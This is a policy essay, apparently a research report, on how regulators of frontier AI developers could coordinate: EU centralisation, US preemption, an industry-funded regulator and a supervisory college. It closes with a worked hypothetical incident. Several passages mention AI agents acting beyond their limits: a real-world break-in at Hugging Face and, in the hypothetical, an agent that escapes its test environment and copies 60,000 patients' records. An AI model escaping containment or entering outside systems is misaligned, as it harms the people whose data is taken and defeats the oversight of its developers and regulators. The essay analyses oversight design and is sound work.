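Rainer Haselmann, Shikhar Singla and Vikrant Vig (2022) compared the ECB with national supervisors by studying companies that borrowed from banks under both. Such a company is equally risky to each bank, so if the bank under the ECB has to hold more capital against its loan, the supervisor is a likely reason. The researchers found that banks under the ECB did have to hold more capital for the same borrower. The ECB also treated banks more equally than national supervisors, which had favoured larger banks.

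They also found drawbacks. Banks' own risk models became less informative under the ECB, perhaps because a central supervisor wants figures it can compare across countries and has less use for local knowledge. Some of the riskiest lending moved to smaller banks that the ECB didn't supervise directly. Companies that depended on the more tightly supervised banks invested less and employed fewer people.

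Using loan records from 15 European countries, Carlo Altavilla and colleagues (2020) found that banks lent less to the riskiest companies, and more to companies that had kept up their payments, when the ECB supervised them. They attributed this to the number and quality of the ECB's supervisors, not to its distance from national politics. If they are right, a national authority with equally good staff might have achieved similar results, and giving the AI Office exclusive powers without enough engineers would achieve little.

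None of this shows that the ECB has prevented bank failures, because large banks fail too rarely to tell. Some of the early effect may also have come from the review of the banks' books. Franco Fiordelisi and colleagues (2017) found that banks due to move to the ECB cut their lending beforehand to improve their capital ratios. The ECB hasn't always been strict either. In 2023 the EU's auditors criticised it for not demanding proportionately more capital from banks with higher risks.

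The ECB only partly replaced national supervisors. Each large bank has a joint team of ECB and national staff, so the ECB still benefits from people who know the local market. National authorities also kept responsibility for enforcing the rules against money laundering. In February 2018 the US Treasury accused the Latvian bank ABLV of laundering money on a large scale. Customers withdrew their deposits, and within two weeks the ECB declared that the bank was failing. The ECB had supervised ABLV's finances for more than three years, but it had no power to investigate money laundering.

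Risky AI work could move out of a central regulator's reach, as risky lending did. If the regulator covers only the largest developers, someone who wants to train a dangerous model may do it at a smaller company.

### Replacing state AI laws with a federal law

In the United States, the debate is mostly about preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. A president can't do this by executive order, so only Congress can create the "one Federal Standard" that Donald Trump demanded in November 2025. The Senate had voted 99 to 1 that summer to remove a preemption measure from a budget bill, and in December congressional leaders left another out of the annual defence bill. The second proposal would have overridden most state AI laws without replacing them with federal rules, according to Axios' *What Trump could do next on state AI laws* (2025).

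Recent proposals would replace the state laws with federal ones. In June 2026, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft bill that would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. LawAI, a legal research institute, called it the best federal attempt so far but opposed passing it as written. LawAI wanted the bill to override fewer state laws and give federal officials somewhat stronger powers.

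In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act with four other members of Congress, two from each party. According to Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Act would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits, and incident reports. The summary names the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws as the Act's targets. States would keep their general laws, their rules on how people use AI, and their laws protecting children.

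The bill is stricter than SB 53 in several ways. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue that had spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years would need a federally licensed outside verifier with continuous access to its records. The secretary of commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, even one the developer used only internally. Fines for breaking the reporting rules could reach $1 million per violation per day, whereas SB 53's limit is $1 million per violation. The summary also lists "loss of control" as a reportable incident without mentioning death or injury, so the law might have covered the break-in at Hugging Face.

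State attorneys general could opt in to receive the reports and sue under the federal law. This partly addresses the worry about losing state enforcement, because California could still enforce the rules if a future administration didn't want to. California could not strengthen the rules, though, and courts might have to decide whether the mandatory standards the state is now planning count as rules on auditing.

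Rep. Jay Obernolte argues that a uniform standard would prevent a patchwork of state rules. The patchwork may be less of a burden than one would expect from the number of laws. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the strictest state bills had failed, while the more modest ones that passed resembled what developers already did. State experiments also gave Congress ideas to copy, and a permanent ban on new experiments would leave it with fewer.

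Mortgage lending shows what can go wrong. In 2004 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency exempted national banks from state laws against predatory lending. Marco Di Maggio, Amir Kermani and Sanket Korgaonkar found that national banks in states with such laws then made more mortgages with penalties for early repayment. Competing lenders that were not exempt responded by increasing their own risky lending. Federal rules at the time did not replace the protections that the state laws had provided. The FRONTIER Act would do better than those rules did, at least on catastrophic risk.

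The White House made the broadest proposal in its March 2026 framework. It asked Congress to override state laws on developers' liability and not to create a new rulemaking agency, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026). Overriding those laws could weaken lawsuits like those eight states filed against OpenAI in October. The FRONTIER Act would probably leave most of those claims alone, because they rest on general consumer protection law.

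Congress had not passed any of these proposals by early December. The FRONTIER Act was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), and will expire in early January unless Congress passes it first. Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress. Londono expects the new members to want heavier regulation (*The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, 2026), but the president could veto it. Jung argued in June that preemption would need support from both parties (*Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, 2026).

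California can accept a federal incident-reporting standard that is at least as strict as SB 53's, which is less drastic than giving one regulator exclusive powers. A developer that chooses to follow the federal standard and then breaks it also breaks California law, so the state's attorney general can still sue. This removes duplicate reports without removing an enforcer, but Congress has not yet created a mandatory federal standard that California could accept.

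### An industry-funded regulator

Another proposal would copy the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. Brokers have to join and pay for it, and the SEC supervises it.

The idea spread quickly in 2026. Thomas says in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (2026) that he proposed an AI version in April. Google backed one in June, and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published his own plan on 14 July. Three days later, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop, for a new body that would report to the SEC. Under Google's version, developers would submit models for testing up to 30 days before release, at first voluntarily and later as a condition of selling them in the United States.

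Hassabis wanted the body running by the end of the year. The White House was still reviewing Bessent's plan in late July. Only Congress can make membership compulsory, but Thomas suggests that the government could start a voluntary version sooner and buy AI only from developers that follow the body's rules.

Supporters mainly argue that such a body could move faster and hire better people than a government agency. Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer earns about $1 million a year, which Congress would be unlikely to let an agency pay. He also thinks the body could better resist political pressure, because the president can now dismiss the heads of independent agencies but could not dismiss a private board. He fears that without such a body the government will keep improvising, as it did after Anthropic released its model Fable 5. The Commerce Department used export controls to force the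 company to disable the model, then lifted the controls after informal negotiations.

One objection is that developers would control the body they pay for. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy compare this arrangement to the credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the companies whose bonds they rated and lost public trust in 2008. Thomas would give independent members a majority on its board, as FINRA does, and let the supervising agency write a rule itself if the body failed to. He would also fund the body through a levy on computing providers, so no single developer paid a large share.

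Nguyen and colleagues don't think a balanced board is enough. They want funders outside the industry to pay for writing the standards, and independent institutions to test the models. Developers would fund only shared testing equipment, and would have to guarantee access to their models, including unreleased ones. This design seems safer, because whoever writes the standard decides what counts as a failure, but it would need a source of money that nobody has yet identified.

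One problem with the Office of Thrift Supervision was that it could lose fees when a bank left for another regulator. A compulsory body would avoid this because OpenAI would have no rival body to join. But without a rival, there may be nobody else to notice if the body goes easy on its members.

Between 2003 and 2005, FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, received credible warnings from at least five sources about Allen Stanford, who was selling fraudulent certificates of deposit. Its staff were unsure whether the certificates fell within their powers. The SEC also missed the fraud, which lasted until 2009 and reached about $7 billion.

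State enforcers have sometimes caught what these bodies missed. In 2002 New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, published emails in which analysts at Merrill Lynch privately disparaged shares they were recommending to the public. Federal regulators and the stockbrokers' self-regulatory body then joined the inquiry, and ten firms settled for about $1.4 billion in 2003. Congress had overridden many state securities rules in 1996 but let the states keep their power to prosecute fraud.

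### What would still overlap

| Reform | Overlap it would remove | Overlap that would remain |
|---|---|---|
| AI Office's exclusive powers | Several national AI authorities examining one developer's own products | Privacy, competition and consumer law; national authorities that oversee business users; regulators outside the EU |
| FRONTIER Act | Separate state rules on catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports | State consumer, privacy and child protection laws; state lawsuits under the federal law; regulators abroad |
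| FINRA-style body | Possibly some separate safety tests by federal agencies | The SEC and FTC; state laws, unless Congress overrides them; regulators abroad |

All three reforms would merge authorities that do the same job within one country or within the EU, and that kind of overlap is the most likely to be wasteful. But a FINRA-style body that did not preempt state law could add to OpenAI's workload, because the company would have to satisfy it as well as California, New York and Illinois.

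None of the three would merge regulators in different countries. Google proposes that, in the long term, each country test its own developers' models and accept the others' approvals. Foreign governments would then depend on an American body, as aviation authorities depended on the FAA before the 737 MAX crashes. Nguyen and colleagues expect that allied governments will be reluctant to accept a body that the American industry pays for, and propose giving those governments seats on it.

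Conflicts between subject areas would also remain, such as whether OpenAI should keep or delete distressed users' conversations. The two demands come from different laws, and a single AI regulator would enforce only one of them.

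## How could oversight of one frontier developer be coordinated?

No single regulator is likely to replace all the others, so OpenAI's regulators will have to work together. Several authors have proposed parts of a system, mostly modeled on banking, but none explains in detail how an AI regulator, a privacy authority and a state attorney general would share oversight of one company.

### Published proposals

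*The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, by Wills and published by the research organisation GovAI, proposes that the law forbid companies to train models using more than a certain amount of computing power unless they accept supervision. Officials could then read internal documents, interview staff and observe meetings. At first they would mostly spread good safety practice from one developer to another. If they found a serious risk, they could delay a launch, require changes to a model or, in an extreme case, revoke a licence.

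Wills thinks supervision suits AI because nobody yet knows which rules AI will need, and officials could learn about the industry before writing any. But officials with so much discretion may act arbitrarily, or go easy on an industry that pays far better than the government. Their files would also attract hackers. The full article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, therefore recommends supervision only where no other kind of regulation would work and the goal is important enough to justify the risk.

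Wills also warns against "mission creep", in which a supervisor of catastrophic risks takes on subjects that other regulators handle better. Even a strong AI supervisor would need some coordination to avoid this, because it can safely leave privacy to the privacy authority only if the two talk to each other.

A more intensive version, dedicated continuous supervision, would give each developer its own team of officials. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had 15 to 20 people working exclusively on each of the eight largest American banking groups. Such teams read daily or weekly reports, meet managers often, and examine a few subjects in depth each year. The argument for copying this is that an unreleased model may be dangerous while its developer is using it internally, so officials who only inspect new releases would come too late. Dedicated teams would be expensive, but only a handful of companies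 work at the frontier.

Constant contact between officials and a company makes capture more likely, meaning that the officials come to serve the company's interests over the public's. Supervisors can reduce this risk by reassigning staff to oversee a different company every few years and making them wait before they take a job with a company they oversaw, and having overlapping agencies also helps.

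Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) calls this a good step but points out that an evaluator isn't a supervisor of the kind banks have. A bank doesn't choose whether to pay its supervisor, both sides know which measures come next if the bank ignores a warning, and the supervisor can ultimately stop the bank from doing something. The paper proposes paying evaluators from a pooled fund and letting them halt certain actions, such as a training run above a set size. A contract could create these powers before any law does. Similarly, New York's banks let their own clearing house examine them and expel members before the United States had a central bank.

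Borgogno and Perrazzelli (2025), who work at Italy's central bank, propose in *From principles to practice* that each country's financial, privacy, competition and telecoms authorities first learn to work together on language models, then deal with their counterparts abroad. In the Netherlands, eight authorities already discuss cases and common themes in an "AI & Algorithm Chamber", which met ten times in roughly its first year and a half. Coordination of this kind needs little new law, but it leaves open who would collect evidence from a developer and what happens when regulators disagree.

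In April 2025 Olivier Guersent, then the European Commission's most senior competition official, suggested that antitrust enforcers copy supervisory colleges. *EU’s Guersent says 'colleges' of antitrust enforcers would focus global enforcement* (Hirst, 2025) reports that he wanted to avoid about 30 authorities bringing essentially the same case against the same company, and that he thought AI was especially suitable for this approach. He conceded that countries would dislike any limit on their power to act themselves.

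*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) gives the most detailed plan for sharing information. Each country or region would have one coordinator, such as the AI Office in the EU. Developers and outside testers would send it reports in a common format about dangerous capabilities, loss of control and security breaches. The coordinator would pass these reports to expert groups that had agreed in advance how to respond. Mehta is mainly concerned with dangers that spread across the industry. For instance, a trick that defeats one developer's safeguards may work on other developers' similar systems before any company has finished its own review.

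*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) goes further, proposing an international agency to harmonise and monitor national rules. Countries that took part would get access to advanced chips in return. In September 2026, leaders of more than 30 mostly European countries called for mandatory testing before release and suggested exploring a new international institution. Komaitis (2026), in *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, supports the testing but prefers a network of separate expert bodies, like the organisations that run different parts of the internet. Komaitis mainly worries that governments will depend on AI companies for the evidence they need to regulate them.

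### Three possible designs

These proposals differ mostly in how much power regulators would give up. The table compares three designs for coordinating one developer's regulators. The designs are inferences from how authorities have shared responsibility for banks, suppliers and privacy cases, and none of the sources above proposes them in this form.

| | Information-sharing agreement | College with a lead regulator and joint examination team | College whose members can bind one another |
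|---|---|---|---|
| Legal change | New information gateways where none exist, for example between California and the EU | The same gateways, plus permission for each regulator to collect evidence through the team | A treaty, or matching laws in every member country |
| Time to set up | Months where gateways exist | About a year for a voluntary version, several for one with legal powers | Many years, if governments agree at all |
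| Duplication | Falls a little, since each regulator still sends its own requests | Falls a lot for evidence, and little for legal argument | Falls most, with one decision for everybody |
| Gaps | Regulators notice them sooner | The team can look for them, but a member still needs power under its own law | Members can make a reluctant regulator act |
| Risk of capture | Low, because the company has to win over each regulator | Moderate, because the team works closely with the company | Low if the company captures only the lead, high if it captures a majority |

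The setup times are rough guesses. Britain took nine years to start overseeing critical suppliers, and it needed only one parliament's consent.

An information-sharing agreement is worth having in any case, but regulators can sign one and do little with it. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which grades countries' AI oversight, sensibly counts a signed memorandum separately from joint investigations and rulings on foreign companies.

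A binding college would be best at correcting a lenient lead regulator. The EU's privacy authorities did this when they raised WhatsApp's fine, but they apply one law, and one court can review their decisions. Britain, Canada, California and the EU share neither a law nor a court, and none of them is likely to let the others outvote it on how to protect its own residents. Guersent's objection about sovereignty therefore seems to rule out this design, at least across the Atlantic.

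It is much weaker against the middle design, because no member would give up its right to decide. Countries also need one another's help. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill* advises the British government to balance its own reach over foreign companies against reliance on others. A college would let Britain use evidence that others had gathered without having to accept their conclusions.

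The case for the middle design is still modest. Cooperation between supervisors showed no benefit for large banks, and a college can't force an inactive member to act. A college for an AI developer would need to be better than most bank colleges at collecting its own evidence, so it needs a joint examination team.

### Who belongs and who leads

A college oversees a company across all its products, which fits Ball and Ramakrishnan's argument that the law should cover developers instead of particular models. The core members would be the authorities that can compel a developer to produce evidence or change its product. For OpenAI, these might be the EU AI Office, the Irish Data Protection Commission, the ICO, Ofcom, Canada's federal privacy commissioner and California's attorney general. A wider group would include any authority with an open case or many affected residents. Its members would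 receive the agreed facts and could add questions to the team's list.

In banking, small countries can be left out of the college that supervises a bank dominating their market, but members of large colleges tend to share less information. Having two groups addresses both problems. The core group would include regulators of different subjects because one regulator may lack powers that another has. The European Central Bank, for example, supervised the Latvian bank ABLV for more than three years without power to investigate money laundering. The members would also agree on a list of problems they must tell one another about, because Swift's overseers kept silent about the US Treasury's access to payment records.

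BCCI showed the danger of having no regulator that really leads. But choosing the lead by the company's address also causes problems. Italy's case against OpenAI ended when the company moved to Dublin. The members should therefore choose the lead, perhaps for two years at a time, based on candidates' legal powers, technical staff and whether they depend on the developer for money. Pending cases would stay with the regulator handling them if the lead or the company's address changed.

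The AI Office is the strongest candidate to lead oversight today because it can demand source code and test models. It can't enter OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters, so California's attorney general would make a useful deputy, with the power to demand documents and testimony before suing.

An American administration might well object to a European authority leading oversight of an American company, and to California helping that authority. In a similar dispute in 2019, the federal government sued California for linking its carbon market with Quebec's, arguing that a state could not make such a deal with a foreign government. A federal court ruled for California in 2020. A non-binding agreement to share evidence looks legally safer than a linked market, though Congress could still override it. Stan (2026) reported in September, in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*,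 that Senate negotiators wanted a federal power to stop unsafe releases and that their draft would override state AI laws.

The college should therefore be able to start without a federal member and keep a place open for one. If Congress gave a federal agency real powers over developers, that agency would have a strong claim to lead the college. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, sees a chance that the new Congress will bring a federal standard and closer ties to Europe. Other regulators would currently find it hard to coordinate with Washington, even if both sides wanted to. ARI (2026), an American advocacy group, complains that the administration regularly prevents releases of frontier models on criteria it hasn't specified.

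### One set of documents

The developer would put each document that several regulators need into one secure store, with a date and a version number. Every core member legally allowed to see a document could read it without asking the lead. Otherwise, the lead could restrict access during a dispute, as the Office of Thrift Supervision restricted the FDIC's access to Washington Mutual's records while the two disagreed about the bank.

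Suppose nine authorities each ask a developer for 40 documents, and 28 of those are the same for all nine. Separately, the company makes 9 × 40 = 360 submissions. With a shared store it submits the 28 common documents once and each authority's 12 remaining documents separately:

28 + (9 × 12) = 136

That is 224 fewer submissions, a cut of 62%. The reduction equals the number of common documents multiplied by one less than the number of authorities. If only 10 of the 40 were common, the total would fall to 280. The real figure for OpenAI's regulators is unknown. Most of the benefit would go to the company, because each authority would still have to read what it had asked for.

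Pooling also lets one misleading document mislead nine regulators at once. Members should keep their right to ask for the other 12 documents, where one regulator is most likely to find what the rest missed. The joint team should also compare a sample of the common documents with the company's original logs and messages.

The risk of leaks is a more serious objection. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a body with early access to every leading developer's models would be one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. A store for one developer would be a less valuable target, but still an attractive one. The model and its source code should therefore never go into the store, and the team should examine them on the developer's own machines. Members that couldn't keep a document secure or confidential would see only a summary of it. Classified test results would stay out of the store, as would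 privileged legal advice until legislators protect it.

Where no law allows regulators to share a developer's information with each other, the developer would have to consent. It might agree so that it doesn't have to answer the same question several times. OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework* lists federal testing, the UK AI Security Institute, the EU's code of practice and three state laws among the arrangements that companies have joined or states have created.

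### A joint plan and separate judgement

Each year the lead would draft a plan of inspections and tests, and the core members would have four weeks to change it. At least one examination should follow a model through every product that uses it. Bank colleges tend to discuss one part of a bank at a time, and nobody assessed the 737 MAX's MCAS system as a whole. Another should cover a subject that colleges for other developers are also studying, such as how companies contain agents during tests. This would help with the industry-wide dangers that concern Mehta.

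The joint examination team would do most of this work. Its biggest difficulty would be depending on the developer for information. Outside testers currently get access only when a company agrees to it, one release at a time and under a confidentiality agreement, as Nguyen and colleagues describe. Mehta suggests a simple way to show how much independent testing a model has had:

score = sum over all testers of (hours × independence × access)

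Independence runs from just above 0 to 1. Access is 1 for a tester who can study the model's internal workings, 0.7 for one who can retrain it, 0.4 for one with a more generous version of the ordinary online interface, and 0.2 for one with only the ordinary interface. If regulators give a developer's own staff an independence weight of 0.3, 500 hours of testing by those staff with full access adds 500 × 0.3 × 1 = 150 points. A fully independent team would add 100 points in 500 hours on the ordinary interface, or 500 points in the same time with full access.

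Mehta calls the access weights placeholders, and a high score doesn't mean a model is safe. But publishing the score beside each finding would show readers how much of the evidence came from the company. Canada's privacy offices, for example, relied on OpenAI's own evaluations of its privacy filter. A member of the college should not close an important issue based on a company's own evaluations if the team could run the tests itself.

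A close-knit team will develop its own blind spots. Each year, a member that took no part in an examination could therefore deliberately repeat that examination's most important test with different methods. Such a check would have helped foreign aviation authorities before the 737 MAX crashes.

The team could also make cautious use of work that companies pay for. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a voluntary accord that six American companies, including OpenAI, signed at the White House on 29 September. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI companies have agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest asking who pays any such auditor and who can dismiss it. If the answer to both is the developer, the college should treat the auditor's report as a company document.

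The same goes for standards. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the three companies plan to set up their own standards body. Its technical work could be very useful to the college. But The Next Web's *AI’s fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing* describes critics' fears that the companies' proposals would lead to rules only the largest developers can afford to follow. *Adapting Financial Regulation’s Institutional Model for Frontier AI* argues in reply that companies already influence policy through private lobbying, and that a formal body would at least make this public. That is a fair point about who writes the standards, but it is not a reason for regulators to let the same companies decide whether they have met them.

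### Deadlines, acting alone and fines

The Canadian investigation took three years, and OpenAI had retired both models long before it ended. A college could aim to publish the facts within six months of opening a case, then give members another six months to apply their own laws. These targets are ambitious, since even the investigation of a single data breach at 23andMe took a year. The college should publish its findings on each issue as soon as they are ready, and a lawsuit against one member should not stop the others.

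Deadlines alone won't make a regulator use its powers. Switzerland's FINMA knew about many of Credit Suisse's faults and still failed to prevent the bank's collapse. If the developer hasn't fixed a serious problem within a year, each core member should have to say publicly whether it will act and why. This would make it harder for one regulator to wait quietly for another, though it wouldn't force any of them to act.

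Any member could also act alone at any time, after giving the others 48 hours' warning unless the danger was too urgent to wait. EU privacy authorities mostly lack this right, so a case can stall if the lead authority does nothing. The right to act alone proved useful in aviation, when China and the EU grounded the 737 MAX before the United States did.

The drawback is that members may give a developer conflicting orders. The lead could then have two weeks to look for a solution that satisfies both. For example, if the Commission and the Irish authority disagreed over whether OpenAI should keep distressed users' conversations, OpenAI might keep a small sample, without names, for a fixed period and delete the rest. If no solution existed, the courts would have to decide which order took priority.

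Before fining a company, each member would also state how much of any earlier penalty covered the same conduct and the same harm, and subtract that amount. It would not subtract a fine that covered only harm in another country. A written rule would make the total easier to predict. The postal company bpost spent years arguing about whether two Belgian authorities had punished it twice, and US Justice Department guidance on crediting other penalties gives companies no right to a reduction.

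### One incident, from the first hour to the sanction

The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body, distinguishes between sharing safety information, reporting an incident and responding to one. A college needs all three, but a single incident report is the easiest place to start. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models already lists suitable contents, including a timeline, the harm, who was affected, the model's role in the chain of events, the root cause and the company's response (Future of Life Institute, 2025).

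The common report should cover any case in which an AI system enters an outside computer without permission, even if nobody is hurt. California's SB 53 did not cover the break-in at Hugging Face because its definitions were narrower. The reporting deadline should run from the first warning sign. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that OpenAI's engineers saw some unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but did not understand its significance until an audit in July. If the deadline ran from the point when a company understood an incident, the company could report it two months after the first sign without breaking the rule.

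A hypothetical developer, Larkfield, has its headquarters in San Francisco, a subsidiary in Dublin and many users in Britain. Early one Tuesday, an agent that Larkfield is testing escapes its test environment. The agent runs on a model that Larkfield already sells. It breaks into the systems of a British company that makes appointment software and copies the records of 60,000 patients at clinics in Britain and Ireland. At nine o'clock, an engineer notices the traffic.

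Within the first hour, Larkfield stops the agent, saves its logs, warns the British company and sends the lead regulator a short notice. The notice lists the model version, the countries involved and whether the agent is still running. The college's rules would require this first notice.

That evening the lead holds a call with the core members. The ICO will deal with the British software company, the Irish Data Protection Commission will contact the Irish clinics, and the AI Office will find out whether other agents could escape the same way. The regulators ask Larkfield to suspend similar tests, and it agrees. If it refused, the college couldn't order it to stop. Each member would have to rely on its own powers, and the AI Office's powers might not cover a test in California.

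Existing legal deadlines now start. Clinics that hold the records generally have 72 hours after learning of the breach to tell their privacy regulator. Under the EU's code, a developer must report a serious incident within 2 to 15 days, depending on its severity, and a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. Larkfield sends the common report on the fourth day. California receives it too, although SB 53 probably wouldn't have required a report because nobody was hurt.

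In the third week, a joint team of eight people from four authorities starts work. California's attorney general demands the engineers' messages, and the AI Office gets access to the model. The team reruns the failed test 50 times in a sealed environment, and the agent escapes seven times. The team also finds a similar connection in the logs from six weeks earlier. Larkfield had left that connection out of its report because its staff thought it was harmless.

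Larkfield sends an update every four weeks until it has dealt with the incident, and a final report within 60 days of doing so, as the EU's code requires. The college publishes its report of the facts in the sixth month, after giving the company 30 days to correct mistakes. The ICO and the Irish authority disagree about whether Larkfield is legally responsible for personal data that its agent took without instructions. The college's report explains the disagreement without trying to settle it.

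All three regulators decide by the end of the year. The AI Office first fines Larkfield €60 million for failing to protect its systems. The Irish authority thinks the harm to Irish patients deserves €20 million, but decides that €12 million of that would punish the same security failure, so it imposes €8 million. The ICO has concluded that Larkfield was responsible after all and fines it the equivalent of €15 million. It doesn't reduce its fine for the AI Office's penalty, because that penalty didn't cover harm in Britain. The three fines total €83 million, instead of the €95 million they would have totalled without the Irish reduction.

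California's attorney general sues Larkfield under SB 53 for breaking its own published safety framework. Larkfield could still appeal each decision, and the €12 million credit would be an obvious point of dispute. But the four authorities would all rely on the same facts, which the company would have explained only once.

### Developers that stay outside

A college for OpenAI would not constrain Chinese developers, and American companies might complain that it put them at a disadvantage. A Hoover Institution paper argues more broadly that frontier development is hard to control with national rules because it takes place all over the world, though it accepts that countries can regulate how people use AI within their borders.

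The complaint about disadvantage applies better to strict rules than to coordination. American developers already face these regulators, and a college should make answering them cheaper. Countries could also form a college for a Chinese company. The European authorities investigating DeepSeek, for example, could share evidence and testing without China's participation. But with no home regulator to help them and no realistic way to inspect the company's offices, they would learn much less about how it trains its models.

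When a developer publishes its model for anyone to download, regulators can test it without permission. But Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that a supervisor then has no company to work inside, and that nobody can recall the copies. For such models, a college would mostly be a shared testing laboratory that warns its members about dangers.

China is unlikely to join a college that examines its companies, but rivals have accepted inspections before. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to inspect each other's missile sites. A common incident report would require much less. Chinese regulators could adopt the same form for their own developers and share only reports of incidents that crossed a border.
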